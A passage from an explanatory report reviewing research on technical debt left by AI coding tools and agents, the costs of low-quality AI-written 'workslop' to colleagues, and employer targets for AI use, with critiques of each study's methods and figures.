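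He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for technical debt in 806 projects that had started using Cursor, the code editor that most of Becker's developers used. The projects were on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

### Warnings and complexity in a small example

He and colleagues used SonarQube, a static analysis program, which means it checks code without running it. SonarQube issues a warning when code breaks one of its rules, for example by including a password or a variable that is never used. It also scores cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow. Each branch adds a point, and an "if" inside another "if" adds one more point for each level above it.

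The two invented functions below calculate the same shipping charge.

```
def charge(paid, weight, express):   # nested version: 9 points
    if paid:                         # 1
        if weight > 20:              # 2
            if express:              # 3
                return 40
            else:                    # 1
                return 25
        else:                        # 1
            return 10
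    else:                            # 1
        return 0

def charge(paid, weight, express):   # flat version: 3 points
    if not paid:                     # 1
        return 0
    if weight <= 20:                 # 1
        return 10
    if express:                      # 1
        return 40
    return 25
```

Both functions always return the same charge, so correctness tests give the same result for both. But a developer adding a student discount will find the right place faster in the flat version. If either function contained an unused old price, SonarQube would issue a warning, although the charge would still be right.

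A project's complexity is the sum of the complexity of its functions, so it can rise because the code gets more tangled or because there is more of it.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

A project can store a file of instructions for Cursor next to its code. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub for these files and treated the date of the first one as the date of adoption. They kept only projects with at least ten GitHub stars, which removes most toy projects. The remaining 806 adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors.

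For each project that adopted Cursor, the researchers looked for up to three that had not adopted it but used the same programming language and had been similarly active over the previous months. This gave 1,380 matched projects. They followed both groups monthly until August 2025 and compared them using difference-in-differences. Their main method compares each adopter's actual results with a prediction of its results without Cursor. If a project had 1,300 warnings and the prediction was 1,000, that would count as a 30% rise.

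In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without it, and made 55% more commits (saved batches of changes). These gains had disappeared after two months, but warnings and code complexity stayed high, averaging 30.3% and 41.6% above the levels predicted without Cursor. The share of duplicated code did not change significantly.

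Most of the new warnings were minor. He and colleagues sampled 195,010 warnings and compared how many new ones the adopting projects received per month before and after adoption, without a control group. Naming violations, leftover clutter, needless complexity and poor style made up about 60% of the net increase. Logic errors and security problems together made up less than 4%, though security warnings roughly doubled, from 1.8 to 3.8 a month.

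The date of an instruction file is an imperfect sign of when a project adopted Cursor. Someone who writes instructions for Cursor may be about to start a large piece of work that would have added a lot of code that month anyway. The file also shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and the rest of the team may not have. He et al. checked this by looking at projects where the people who edited the file had made at least 80% of the commits. Warnings and complexity rose more in those projects, as one would expect if Cursor was the cause.

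A more serious problem is that the quality results depend on the statistical method. In an appendix, He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other versions of difference-in-differences. One is an older method that can give biased results when projects adopt at different times. The other estimates the effect separately for the projects that adopted in each month, then averages the estimates. In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant.

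| | Main method | Older method | Group by group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | +3% (n.s.) | +18% | −1% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (n.s.) |
| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (n.s.) |

All three methods show that adopters added more code, but the group-by-group method shows no increase in warnings or complexity. He et al. suggest that it may lack the statistical power to detect one, since many of the monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects. But the method's standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of about −30% to +15% for warnings and −23% to +20% for complexity. The main estimates lie outside both intervals, so low power can't be the whole explanation. The methods also adjust for different things, and statisticians disagree about which adjustment is better here. In the appendix, He et al. advise caution about the quality results,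 but their abstract presents them without this warning.

### How much the debt slowed projects down

He and colleagues then estimated whether projects with greater complexity or more warnings later grew more slowly. Using 14,755 monthly records from adopters and matched projects, they related the lines a project added in one month to its complexity or warnings the month before. They adjusted for the project's size, its recent output and whether it had adopted Cursor.

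Simply comparing a project's complexity with its later output could confuse cause and effect, because a burst of work makes a project more complex and is often followed by a quiet month, even if the complexity doesn't slow work down. The study therefore used the generalised method of moments, which in effect predicts each month's complexity from its level two and three months earlier and uses only the predicted part to explain later output.

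The coefficients, on a logarithmic scale, are −0.718 for complexity and −0.588 for warnings. Doubling a project's complexity therefore reduces the lines it adds the next month by 39% (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61), and doubling its warnings reduces them by about 33%. The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, which do not follow from the published coefficients.

Adoption did not double complexity or warnings. With the average increases in the main analysis, the same calculation gives about 22% fewer lines a month because of complexity, or 14% fewer because of warnings. These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together.

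The increase in complexity is too small to explain why the gains disappeared. In the same statistical model, Cursor alone makes a project add about 2.8 times as many lines, so complexity would have to rise to more than four times its old level to cancel the gain. He et al. call this unlikely and suggest that many developers also got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions. This fits that explanation, but people also tend to edit instructions when they are busy with a project.

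There are reasons not to rely heavily on the size of this drag. The technique assumes that complexity two or three months ago affects today's output only through today's complexity. A nearly finished project breaks that assumption. Its code has been complex for months, but it gets fewer new lines simply because little is left to add. The statistical checks that He and colleagues ran did not detect a problem, but they can't rule one out. The estimate also uses all the projects, so it describes complex code in general, not AI code in particular.

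The model also fits poorly with the main analysis. Even after subtracting the slowdown from debt, it implies that adopters should have added more than twice as many lines as they would have without agents, whereas the main analysis found 29% more on average. The evidence that debt slows projects down is reasonable and agrees with earlier research on ordinary software, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

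### The same method applied to newer agents

Cursor's users mostly work with the AI inside an editor. Agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code can work alone and then submit a pull request, a set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge (accept) or reject. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the Cursor study's method to projects that had received at least ten pull requests from agents. Most had adopted agents in the spring or early summer of 2025.

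They separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor.

| | Agent was the first AI tool | Already used an AI editor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | +36% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (n.s.) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (n.s.) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose in both groups, but only newcomers to AI produced more code. The 39% increase in complexity that Agarwal and colleagues report in their abstract is the average of the two groups.

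The results are weaker for projects that already used an AI editor. The researchers found only 73 matches for these 117 projects, and complexity was already significantly higher two months before the first agent pull request. Agents can't have caused that early rise, so the projects may have been growing more complex for other reasons, perhaps including the AI editor itself. Agarwal and colleagues describe such early differences as isolated but concerning.

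### What happens to agent code after a merge

Project totals can't show whether the new debt is in agents' code or people's code, so other researchers have followed individual changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, all from projects with more than 100 stars. Five agents wrote 33,596 of them and people wrote 4,027. The study followed the merged ones for 90 days.

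Kraishan measured upkeep by counting later commits to the file that a pull request had changed most, then dividing by the number of lines in the pull request. No agent's code needed more upkeep per line than code written by people. Claude Code's needed the least, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people's code.

However, the size of the pull requests could explain most of Claude Code's advantage. Three later commits give a score of 6 per 100 lines after a 50-line change, but 0.6 after a 500-line change. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 lines and people's had 52, a ratio close to the ratio between their upkeep scores. Without the division by size, Claude Code's files had only negligibly fewer later commits than people's.

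Differences between products were clearer in how often developers reversed a merged change.

| Who wrote the change | Reversed within 90 days |
| --- | --- |
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had reversal rates significantly different from people's, and even these differences may reflect how people used the agents more than the quality of the agents' code. About 71% of the agents' pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample, so Codex may have worked on easier tasks or in projects that rarely reverse changes. Kraishan identified reversals by searching the messages of later commits to the same file, which misses cases where developers rewrite bad code without calling it a reversal and may count reversals of other changes to that file.

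Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agent-created files received about half as many commits as the human-created files, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, developers made only 9% fewer commits to the agent-created files (1,543 against 1,695). Bug fixes made up 11.7% of commits to the agent-created files and 16.8% of commits to the human-created files.

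Fewer commits may mean that the agents' files worked well, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand, or that some files may not be in active use. The nested shipping function could go unchanged for years because nobody wants to edit it.

People made 83% of the commits to the agents' files, so someone who saves time by using an agent for the first version may leave the upkeep to colleagues, as can happen with documents.

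*Will It Survive?* (2026) measured how long individual lines of code last. It followed the lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects until someone changed them or 2025 ended, and compared agents' lines with people's within the same project. It found that agents' and people's code needed changes for nearly the same reasons. One apparent difference arose because a keyword search for "auth", meant to find work on authentication, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line in some commits.

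*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that the same code by Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on how researchers track lines, weight them and choose the period. Results also vary greatly between projects. In one, developers changed 17% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93% of the human lines. In another, they changed 73% of the agent lines and 1% of the human lines, although the 73% is based on only 30 lines.

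### When others build on AI-written code

A more direct way to measure technical debt is to have somebody new extend the code and see how hard it is. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes. Those who liked working with AI could use it, and the others worked without it. In the second phase, 75 new people each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

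| | Received code written with AI | Received code written without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |

The 37-minute difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in the quality of the extended programs. The experiment therefore gives no sign that AI-assisted code is harder to extend, but it can't rule out a slowdown of about 20%, which would matter in a large company.

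The random assignment in the second phase is a strength, but only a third of the people invited to that phase submitted a working program. The developers who used AI in the first phase had chosen to use it, so they may have differed from the others in skill. The experiment took place in late 2024, when most participants used autocomplete or a chat model and none gave the whole job to an agent.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested newer models, but had agents instead of people do the later work. They took tasks from four coding benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions that each task required changing. An agent rewrote the missing code until it passed the tests for the original behaviour. The same agent then tried to complete the task, which was to fix a bug or add a feature, once on its own version and once on the human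 original.

The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. On the 406 tasks that could be compared across all four, the agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better in three and the same in one. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% of tasks solved to 32.0% (13.1 points before rounding). On average, success fell by 8 points on restructuring tasks and 4 points on bug fixes.

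Patel and colleagues then looked at tasks where an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. Complexity and similar scores did not predict which version that was. A better predictor was whether the agent's version handled errors or unusual input differently from the human original. In an invented example, a function looks up a customer's discount. For an unknown customer, the human version stops with an error and the agent's version returns zero. Both pass the tests because no test tries an unknown customer. The next task is to show "customer not found" when the error occurs. On the agent's version, the message never appears and the customer pays full price.

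However, a second AI model judged that such a difference had directly caused the failure in only about 21% of the cases it examined. Some of the gap may also arise because the rest of the program, and the tests for the follow-up task, were developed around the human version, so a rewritten function might not fit even if it isn't badly written. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen the human code in training.

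### Why the studies disagree

Studies of whole projects mostly find more technical debt, while studies of single changes mostly don't. Both can be right, because if AI helps a team write 30% more code of the same quality as before, the project accumulates more debt even though the individual changes are no worse.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Warnings | 200 | 260 |
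| Warnings per 1,000 lines | 20 | 20 |
| Hours of upkeep a month, at 2 per 1,000 lines | 20 | 26 |

Kraishan's approach would show no difference, but a count for the whole project would show 30% more warnings. The team spends six more hours a month on upkeep. Whether that is a loss depends on what the extra 3,000 lines do, since a larger program that serves more users normally needs more upkeep.

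Growth seems to explain much of the rise in warnings after projects adopted Cursor. When He and colleagues related warnings to output and size in their second analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings beyond what project size predicted, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. The warnings result is hard to reconcile with the 30% rise in the main analysis, which also adjusted for lines of code. Growth also can't explain why complexity rose in the projects that had already used an AI editor, because adopting agents didn't increase the amount of code they added.

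The studies also cover different code. Kraishan's study and the one by Sawada and colleagues could follow only code that maintainers had merged. Maintainers accepted 83% of Codex's pull requests in Kraishan's sample but 43% of Copilot's, so the measure of Copilot's upkeep left out a lot of weak work, though reviewers still had to read it. These projects had more than 100 stars, while half of the Cursor adopters had 51 or fewer. Popular projects can probably be stricter about what they merge, which would keep out more bad code.

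Some of the code that studies count as human may have been written with AI. A person who opens a pull request may have used a chat model to write it, and projects in the control groups may use AI tools that leave no trace. Both would make the difference between AI and human work look smaller than it is.

The generation of tool also matters, but the studies don't show a clear trend over time. Borg and colleagues used the oldest tools and found no harm, while Patel and colleagues used the newest models and found some harm. People extended the code in Borg's experiment and agents extended it in Patel's, so comparing the two can't show whether AI code has got worse. People still make most of the later changes, so a test like Borg's with current agents and a large program would be more useful. All the code in the studies of real projects dates from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents may leave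 more or less technical debt.

The last disagreement is about whether SonarQube's warnings indicate real problems. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) reports that some kinds of issue are linked to faults and later changes, but only weakly. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) cites research in which the number of rule violations in a file was unrelated to how long developers took to fix problems there. In another test it cites, only 18% of SonarQube's warnings matched problems that people had identified by hand. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* was written by researchers with ties to CodeScene, a rival tool, but the findings it cites come from a different group.

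A 30% rise in warnings therefore doesn't mean that upkeep takes 30% longer. Complexity is a better guide in principle, since tangled code is harder to read. But it did not predict the agents' failures in Patel's experiment, and a complexity score would not show that the discount function's error was missing.

### Instruction files as a remedy

If agents write tangled code because they lack information about a project's conventions, supplying it might help. Many projects now include a text file, often called AGENTS.md, with rules such as "always use named constants" or "run the tests before you finish".

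In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the projects from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, grouping them by whether they had such files or similar AI settings by November 2025. Of the 509 projects they could still find, 273 had them. The main comparison covers only projects whose first AI tool was an agent.

| After adopting agents | No instruction files | Instruction files |
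| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Code complexity rose half as much in projects with instruction files, even though they added more code. But the two complexity estimates differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the gap could be due to chance. Projects with instruction files were also far more popular, averaging 4,907 stars against 831, and their teams may have reviewed code more carefully in general.

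A bigger problem is that only 3.8% of the projects with files in this comparison had added their first one before the month in which they adopted the agent, and the files can't have influenced code that agents wrote before the files existed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reason that teams may have added files because quality was getting worse, in which case the true benefit would be larger than it looks. They still describe the result as a hypothesis to test.

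The Cursor study gives a reason for doubt, because complexity rose by 42% in its main analysis even though all 806 projects had an instruction file, which is how He and colleagues identified adopters. The tool and the period were different, but having a file was not enough to prevent the rise.

Experiments that add or remove context files, such as AGENTS.md, have found little benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without the files. The agents mostly followed the instructions, ran more tests and explored more of the code, which made every task take more steps and cost more. Files written by developers raised the success rate slightly and files written by AI lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper recommends including only specific instructions that an agent could not work out from the code. *Do Context Files Help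 Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller test with three Python projects, also found no measurable gain in correctness, although one way of supplying the file reduced unnecessary test runs.

Both experiments tested the files by whether the agent completed its task, which is a poor measure of technical debt. An agent could pass with either version of the shipping function. To find out whether instructions make code easier to maintain, researchers would have to assign the files to tasks at random and then have other developers extend the resulting code, as Borg's participants did.

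## What low-quality AI work costs the people who receive it

Tests and reviewers may catch weak code before anyone has to build on it, but reports, emails and slides usually reach colleagues without either check. In September 2025, researchers from Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells leadership coaching, gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. They also estimated what it costs recipients.

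### How the workslop figures were built

The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, the survey described workslop without using the word. Of the participants, 40% had received some in the previous month, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour 56 minutes on each case. The researchers valued the lost time at $186 a month, based on the participants' average salary. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the annual loss at $9 million for a company of 10,000 people.

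BetterUp labels the $186 a month as a cost per employee, but its yearly total for a company of 10,000 only makes sense if $186 is the cost per affected employee. That is $2,232 a year. The company would lose $22.3 million if all 10,000 employees lost that much and $8.9 million if 40% did, and the second figure matches BetterUp's total after rounding. Averaged over all employees, the loss is about $74 a month.

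At an assumed wage of $48 an hour, the 116 minutes spent on each case cost about $93, so a monthly cost of $186 implies that an affected worker dealt with about two cases. Particle.news' *'Workslop' Emerges as a Key Drag on Workplace AI, New Research Finds* reports that, in the same survey, about 15.4% of the content workers received was workslop. Two cases would be 15.4% of only 13 items a month, and most desk workers receive far more emails and documents than that. Participants may have been thinking only of longer documents, or most of the workslop may have taken them little time. Multiplying 15.4% of someone's inbox by 116 minutes would therefore greatly exaggerate the time lost.

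About half of the people who received low-quality AI work thought the sender was less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 22% felt offended. That gives senders some reason to take care, but only if the recipient notices the problem. Among participants who used AI at work, 18% admitted sending AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality". This is compatible with 40% receiving it, because one person can send a report to many colleagues, and some senders may not have admitted it or known their work was poor.

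### Weaknesses of the survey

Participants estimated the time from memory. Irritating cases are easier to remember than trivial ones, and people may count a case from six weeks ago as last month's. The average can also hide large differences between cases. If eight of ten cases took 20 minutes and the other two took 500, the average would be 116 minutes, although a typical case took 20. The total loss would be the same as if every case had taken 116 minutes, but a manager could avoid most of it by preventing the two long cases.

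Participants also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. Shaib and colleagues noted that human writing can read as slop, so a reader may blame AI for an empty report that a person wrote. Readers may also not notice AI use in a good report. The survey therefore can't show what share of AI-assisted work is bad.

A larger gap is that the researchers gave no comparable figure for poor work done without AI. Axios points out that employees wrote bad memos, slides and emails long before AI. Suppose an office produced 20 poor reports a month before it had AI and 24 afterwards, and each cost a reader 116 minutes. Readers who blamed AI for all 24 would attribute about 46 lost hours a month to it, when AI had added only about 8.

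BetterUp has a commercial interest in a large figure. In an infographic, it describes workslop as a leadership problem and offers its own platform as the solution, directly above its note on survey methods. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and an academic, Jeffrey Hancock, led Stanford's part of the work. But the $9 million comes from multiplying people's estimates by thousands of employees and twelve months, which also multiplies any error in those estimates.

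### When a sender's savings disappear

The 116 minutes can still show how quickly a reader's loss could cancel a sender's gain. The sum below is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose AI saves the writer of a report 45 minutes, and a report that fails costs each reader 116 minutes. The gain is gone when

failure rate = minutes saved ÷ (number of readers × minutes each reader loses)

With one reader, that is 45 ÷ 116, or 39%.

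| Readers | Failure rate at which the gain is gone |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 4% |

This reverses Lijo's break-even calculation by starting from the cost of a failure and finding the share of reports that may fail.

The table is based on every reader losing the full 116 minutes, but the first person to spot the problem may warn the others. If one reader loses 116 minutes and two others lose 10 each, the break-even rate for three readers rises from 13% to 33%. The break-even rate also counts only failures beyond those that would have happened without AI. If 10% of reports written by hand would have failed, AI reports could fail up to 49% of the time with one reader, or 23% with three who each lose the full 116 minutes, before the office lost time overall.

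The survey's 15.4% is a share of everything people received, including work done without AI. It therefore doesn't show that AI reports save time with one reader and waste it with three, even though it lies between the break-even rates of 39% and 13%. If AI had a part in two fifths of those documents, 38.5% of the AI-assisted ones would be workslop, which is almost exactly the break-even rate for a single reader. Recipients couldn't know how many documents AI had a part in.

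The sender in this example saves 45 minutes whether or not the report fails. In the next table, 30% of reports fail if the sender doesn't check them, and a 15-minute check cuts that to 10%. All figures are in minutes per report.

| | No check | 15-minute check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender's time saved | 45 | 30 |
| Average loss with one reader | 35 | 12 |
| Net gain with one reader | 10 | 18 |
| Average loss with three readers | 104 | 35 |
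| Net gain with three readers | −59 | −5 |

The check saves one reader about 23 minutes on average and three readers about 70 in total, so it is worthwhile for the office in both cases. A sender who considers only their own time will skip it. Gizmodo quotes the survey's researchers as writing that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". Kate Niederhoffer, vice president of BetterUp Labs, told Axios that people can use AI to pretend to finish 20 tasks while passing a lot of hidden work to their colleagues.

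### Why checking has no clear end

In practice, checking an AI-written report doesn't take a fixed time like the 15 minutes in the table, because the checker can't tell when they have found every error. If they find two wrong figures, those may be the only ones, or the report may be full of them. If they find none, the report may be correct, or they may have checked the wrong sentences. And if the AI has left out an important competitor, the report has no sentence about it to check.

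The time a recipient spends checking AI work therefore depends partly on when they decide to stop. Suppose a report contains five errors, each reading takes 20 minutes and catches 70% of the remaining errors, and each missed error takes up an hour of the recipient's time. The first two readings save more time than they take, but a third would save only about 19 minutes on average.

| Reading | Errors caught | Errors left | Recipient's minutes saved |
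| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3.5 | 1.5 | 210 |
| Second | 1.05 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.14 | 19 |

The third reading takes 20 minutes and saves the recipient 19, so it is slightly better to stop after the second. Even a sender who cares as much about the recipient's time as their own will therefore leave an average of 0.45 errors in each report. Here too, each reading improves quality less than the one before, but the sender can't see by how much because they don't know how many errors the report had to begin with. If it had only one, the second reading would take 20 minutes and save 13. The errors missed on the first reading are also probably harder to spot, so a second reading may catch fewer than 70% of them.

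The problem remains even with better models. If only one report in 20 contains an error, a 20-minute reading catches an average of 0.035 errors, so it is worth the time only if a missed error would waste more than about nine and a half hours. For most documents, it then makes sense to skip the check, and recipients occasionally get a wrong figure from a source that is usually right.

Checking a report usually takes the recipient longer than it would have taken the sender, who knows where the figures came from. Recipients who have had bad reports may also start checking good ones. If a manager receives 20 reports a month, two of which are workslop, and spends ten extra minutes on each of the other 18, that adds three hours to the nearly four spent on the bad ones. The survey asked about the time people spent on each case of workslop, so its figures probably leave out this cost and may be too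 low.

### What AI users say about their own output

The workslop survey asked recipients about bad work, while the European Central Bank (ECB) asked people who use AI about their own work in the June 2026 round of its Consumer Expectations Survey. The ECB published the results in a blog post, Meyer's *AI, jobs and prices* (2026). Of the people who used AI at work, 56% said they completed more work and 47% said the quality of their work was better, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*.

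Whether people did more work and whether they did better work were separate questions, and EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) warns that the two groups can overlap. If the same people answered both questions, between 3% and 47% reported both improvements, and up to 44% may have reported neither. The figures can't show whether people who produced more did so at the expense of quality.

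Users whose output had not risen most often attributed this to the time they needed to check and correct what the AI produced. Others said that AI didn't fit their tasks or that they found it hard to keep control of the process. These answers support the idea that checking uses up much of the time AI saves for at least some people. But people could choose several reasons, and the survey didn't record how long anyone spent checking.

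Of those who did more work, 62% credited help with finding or processing information and 51% credited lower effort. In the experiment with 128 knowledge workers, finding information was the task that people with AI finished faster but did worse. If the same happens in euro area offices, some of the gains people report may be in work with errors they didn't notice. The ECB's respondents judged their own output, and their colleagues and clients didn't assess it.

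### Financial articles that readers reacted to less

A study of financial articles gives better evidence on recipients because it measures what readers did. Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou examined about 76,000 articles from Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish analyses of companies. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises their results.

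According to AI-detection programs, the share of Seeking Alpha articles written with AI rose from about 1.6% after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 to a peak of 13.5%. It fell steeply after the site equated AI use with plagiarism and enforced a ban in 2023. Authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, and this advantage also reversed after the ban. The reversal makes it less likely that adopters were just more productive writers to begin with.

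The researchers compared how much investors traded in the ten minutes before and after an article came out.

| | Written without AI | Written with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in trading volume | 15.6% | 8.0% |

AI articles also moved share prices less, drew fewer comments and became Editor's Picks less often. As a rough estimate, if an author's output rises from 100 articles to 133 and each has about half the effect, the total effect falls by about a third. The author would need to write almost twice as many articles as before to restore it. This estimate assumes that adopters wrote everything with AI, and trading volume is only a proxy for how useful an article is.

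The short window makes it unlikely that other news explains the trading, but the writers and companies behind the two kinds of article may still differ. Weaker analysts may have used AI more, and AI articles more often covered small companies that few people follow. Contributors with at least 18 months on the site before ChatGPT got significantly stronger reactions to their AI articles than newcomers did, so part of the gap comes from who used the tool. Random errors by the detection programs would hide part of the gap, while a tendency to flag dull human articles as AI would exaggerate it.

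The cheaper articles also had a benefit. At the peak of AI use, the share of companies that received any coverage rose from about 40% to 47%, and shares became 5% to 6% more liquid, meaning they were easier to buy and sell. A mediocre article may be better than none for a company that nobody had written about. These market-wide changes are harder to attribute to AI than the reactions to single articles, because much else changed in financial markets in 2022 and 2023.

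Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, are more positive about AI on the same site. They find that the optimism or pessimism of AI-assisted posts predicts later share returns, and that AI use is associated with a smaller gap between buying and selling prices. On WallStreetBets, a forum for amateur traders, they instead find signs that AI distorted beliefs.

The two results for Seeking Alpha are compatible. If investors pay too little attention to AI articles at first, prices will adjust later and the articles will predict returns. In that case, the weak reaction would partly reflect readers' distrust rather than poor content. Readers may behave differently elsewhere. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports the opposite association for engagement, though people can engage with a post that tells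 them nothing useful.

The Seeking Alpha articles from the period of heavy AI use all date from 2022 and 2023, so the size of the quality gap is a historical measurement. Readers still face the same problem when authors can publish more for the same effort, because someone other than the authors has to spend time sorting through the extra articles.

### When employers set targets for using AI

Some employers track or reward AI use, so workers may use it even when they don't expect it to help. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, set a 75% usage target for many employees in its US advisory business and gave them a dashboard to track their progress, according to People Matters' *KPMG sets 75% AI usage target for employees via internal dashboard*. Omnisend, a marketing software company, offered raises of 2% to 4% to outstanding AI users, according to Fortune (2026).

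Omnisend's criteria, which include the time and money AI saves and the tangible results of people's AI workflows, are more sensible than counting requests. But an employee can save 45 minutes on a report that takes up two hours of a colleague's time, and measuring only the employee's time would reward that. Fortune also describes a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer. A usage target penalises them even though they may have been right.

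*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of a monthly target for AI use at a large Chinese medical device maker. In March 2025, the firm gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant with access to internal documents. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. On 31 March, the firm ordered about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target got a warning, and repeated failures led to a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

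The order got people to try the tool, and 59.1% had used it at least once by the end of June. But Gong, Hou and colleagues had access to every query and found that 31% either exactly repeated the same person's earlier queries or had nothing to do with work. Among active users, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% sent no more than 220. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month and 7% to 8% in the last days. In a case note on the same firm, Gong, Li and Pu add that the warning applied only below 180 queries, which means many employees sent 20 more than they needed to avoid it.

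After complaints about the time this took, headquarters halved the target to 100 in July 2025 without having looked at the queries. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as an order and others as a suggestion, so 19 branches switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 kept the old target until at least December. Gong, Hou and colleagues used these different dates for a difference-in-differences comparison.

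| After the switch to 100 queries | Change per employee per month |
| --- | --- |
| All queries | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (not significant) |
| Sales, for sales staff | +7% |

Total queries fell by 30%, but about 90% of the queries that disappeared had been worthless, and employees sent about 11 more queries a month with the highest score for relevance to work. A manager looking only at the total would have seen a setback.

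The rise in sales is harder to explain. Even if each of the 26 worthless queries took five minutes, dropping them would free just over two hours a month, or a little more than 1% of working time. The rest of the rise would have to come from better use of the assistant, or from sales staff no longer rushing to meet the quota at the end of the month, when they may also be trying to close deals. The estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the true gain could be from about 1% to 13%. The freed time alone might explain a gain at the low end of that range.

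Only eight branches had sales data for individual employees. Branches also chose when to switch, and better-managed ones might have switched sooner. However, sales in the two groups had moved in parallel before the change, and the result held when the researchers left out any one branch.

The firm introduced the 200-query target everywhere at once, so the comparison can't show whether a target was better than none. The target got many people to make the effort to try the tool, and some of them may have kept using it for good reasons. The queries went to an AI assistant, not to colleagues, so the study doesn't show that targets cause workslop. But an employee who has to prove that they use AI can do so just as easily by pasting its text into a report that somebody else has to read.

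### What follows for net gains

In August 2026, ECB economists reported that the median user of AI at work saved three hours in a typical week, about 7.7% of the median working time. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) gives the survey's size as about 20,000 people in 11 countries. Three hours a week is 13 hours a month, and if an affected American worker deals with two cases of workslop a month, they lose a little under four hours. On these figures, someone who both uses AI and receives workslop still saves about nine hours a month.

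This compares Europeans' estimates of their savings with Americans' memories of their losses, so it doesn't measure a net gain. The losses would exceed the savings only if people lost more than three times as much as they remembered or saved less than a third of what they believed. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so errors that large do happen, though the tools have improved since.

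Time saved is also a poor measure of value, which can grow much less than speed. According to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026), the ECB similarly distinguishes faster tasks from gains for whole organisations, which depend partly on whether employers change how work is done.

Fortune (2025) presents workslop as a possible reason why many companies see little return from AI, whereas an MIT report attributed the low returns to people and organisations not knowing how to use the tools. The workslop survey didn't measure any company's returns, so it can't be used to choose between these explanations. Workslop might also be a sign of the problem MIT described, since people who don't know how to use AI well are more likely to send colleagues something useless.

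Most experiments also miss the recipients' losses, and some would count them as gains. Suppose Ana and Ben are on the same team and each normally needs 480 minutes to finish a day's work. A researcher gives AI only to Ana. She now finishes in 435 minutes, but Ben spends 30 extra minutes repairing a report she sent him, so he needs 510. Comparing Ana with Ben would suggest that AI saved 75 minutes, although the two of them together saved only 15.

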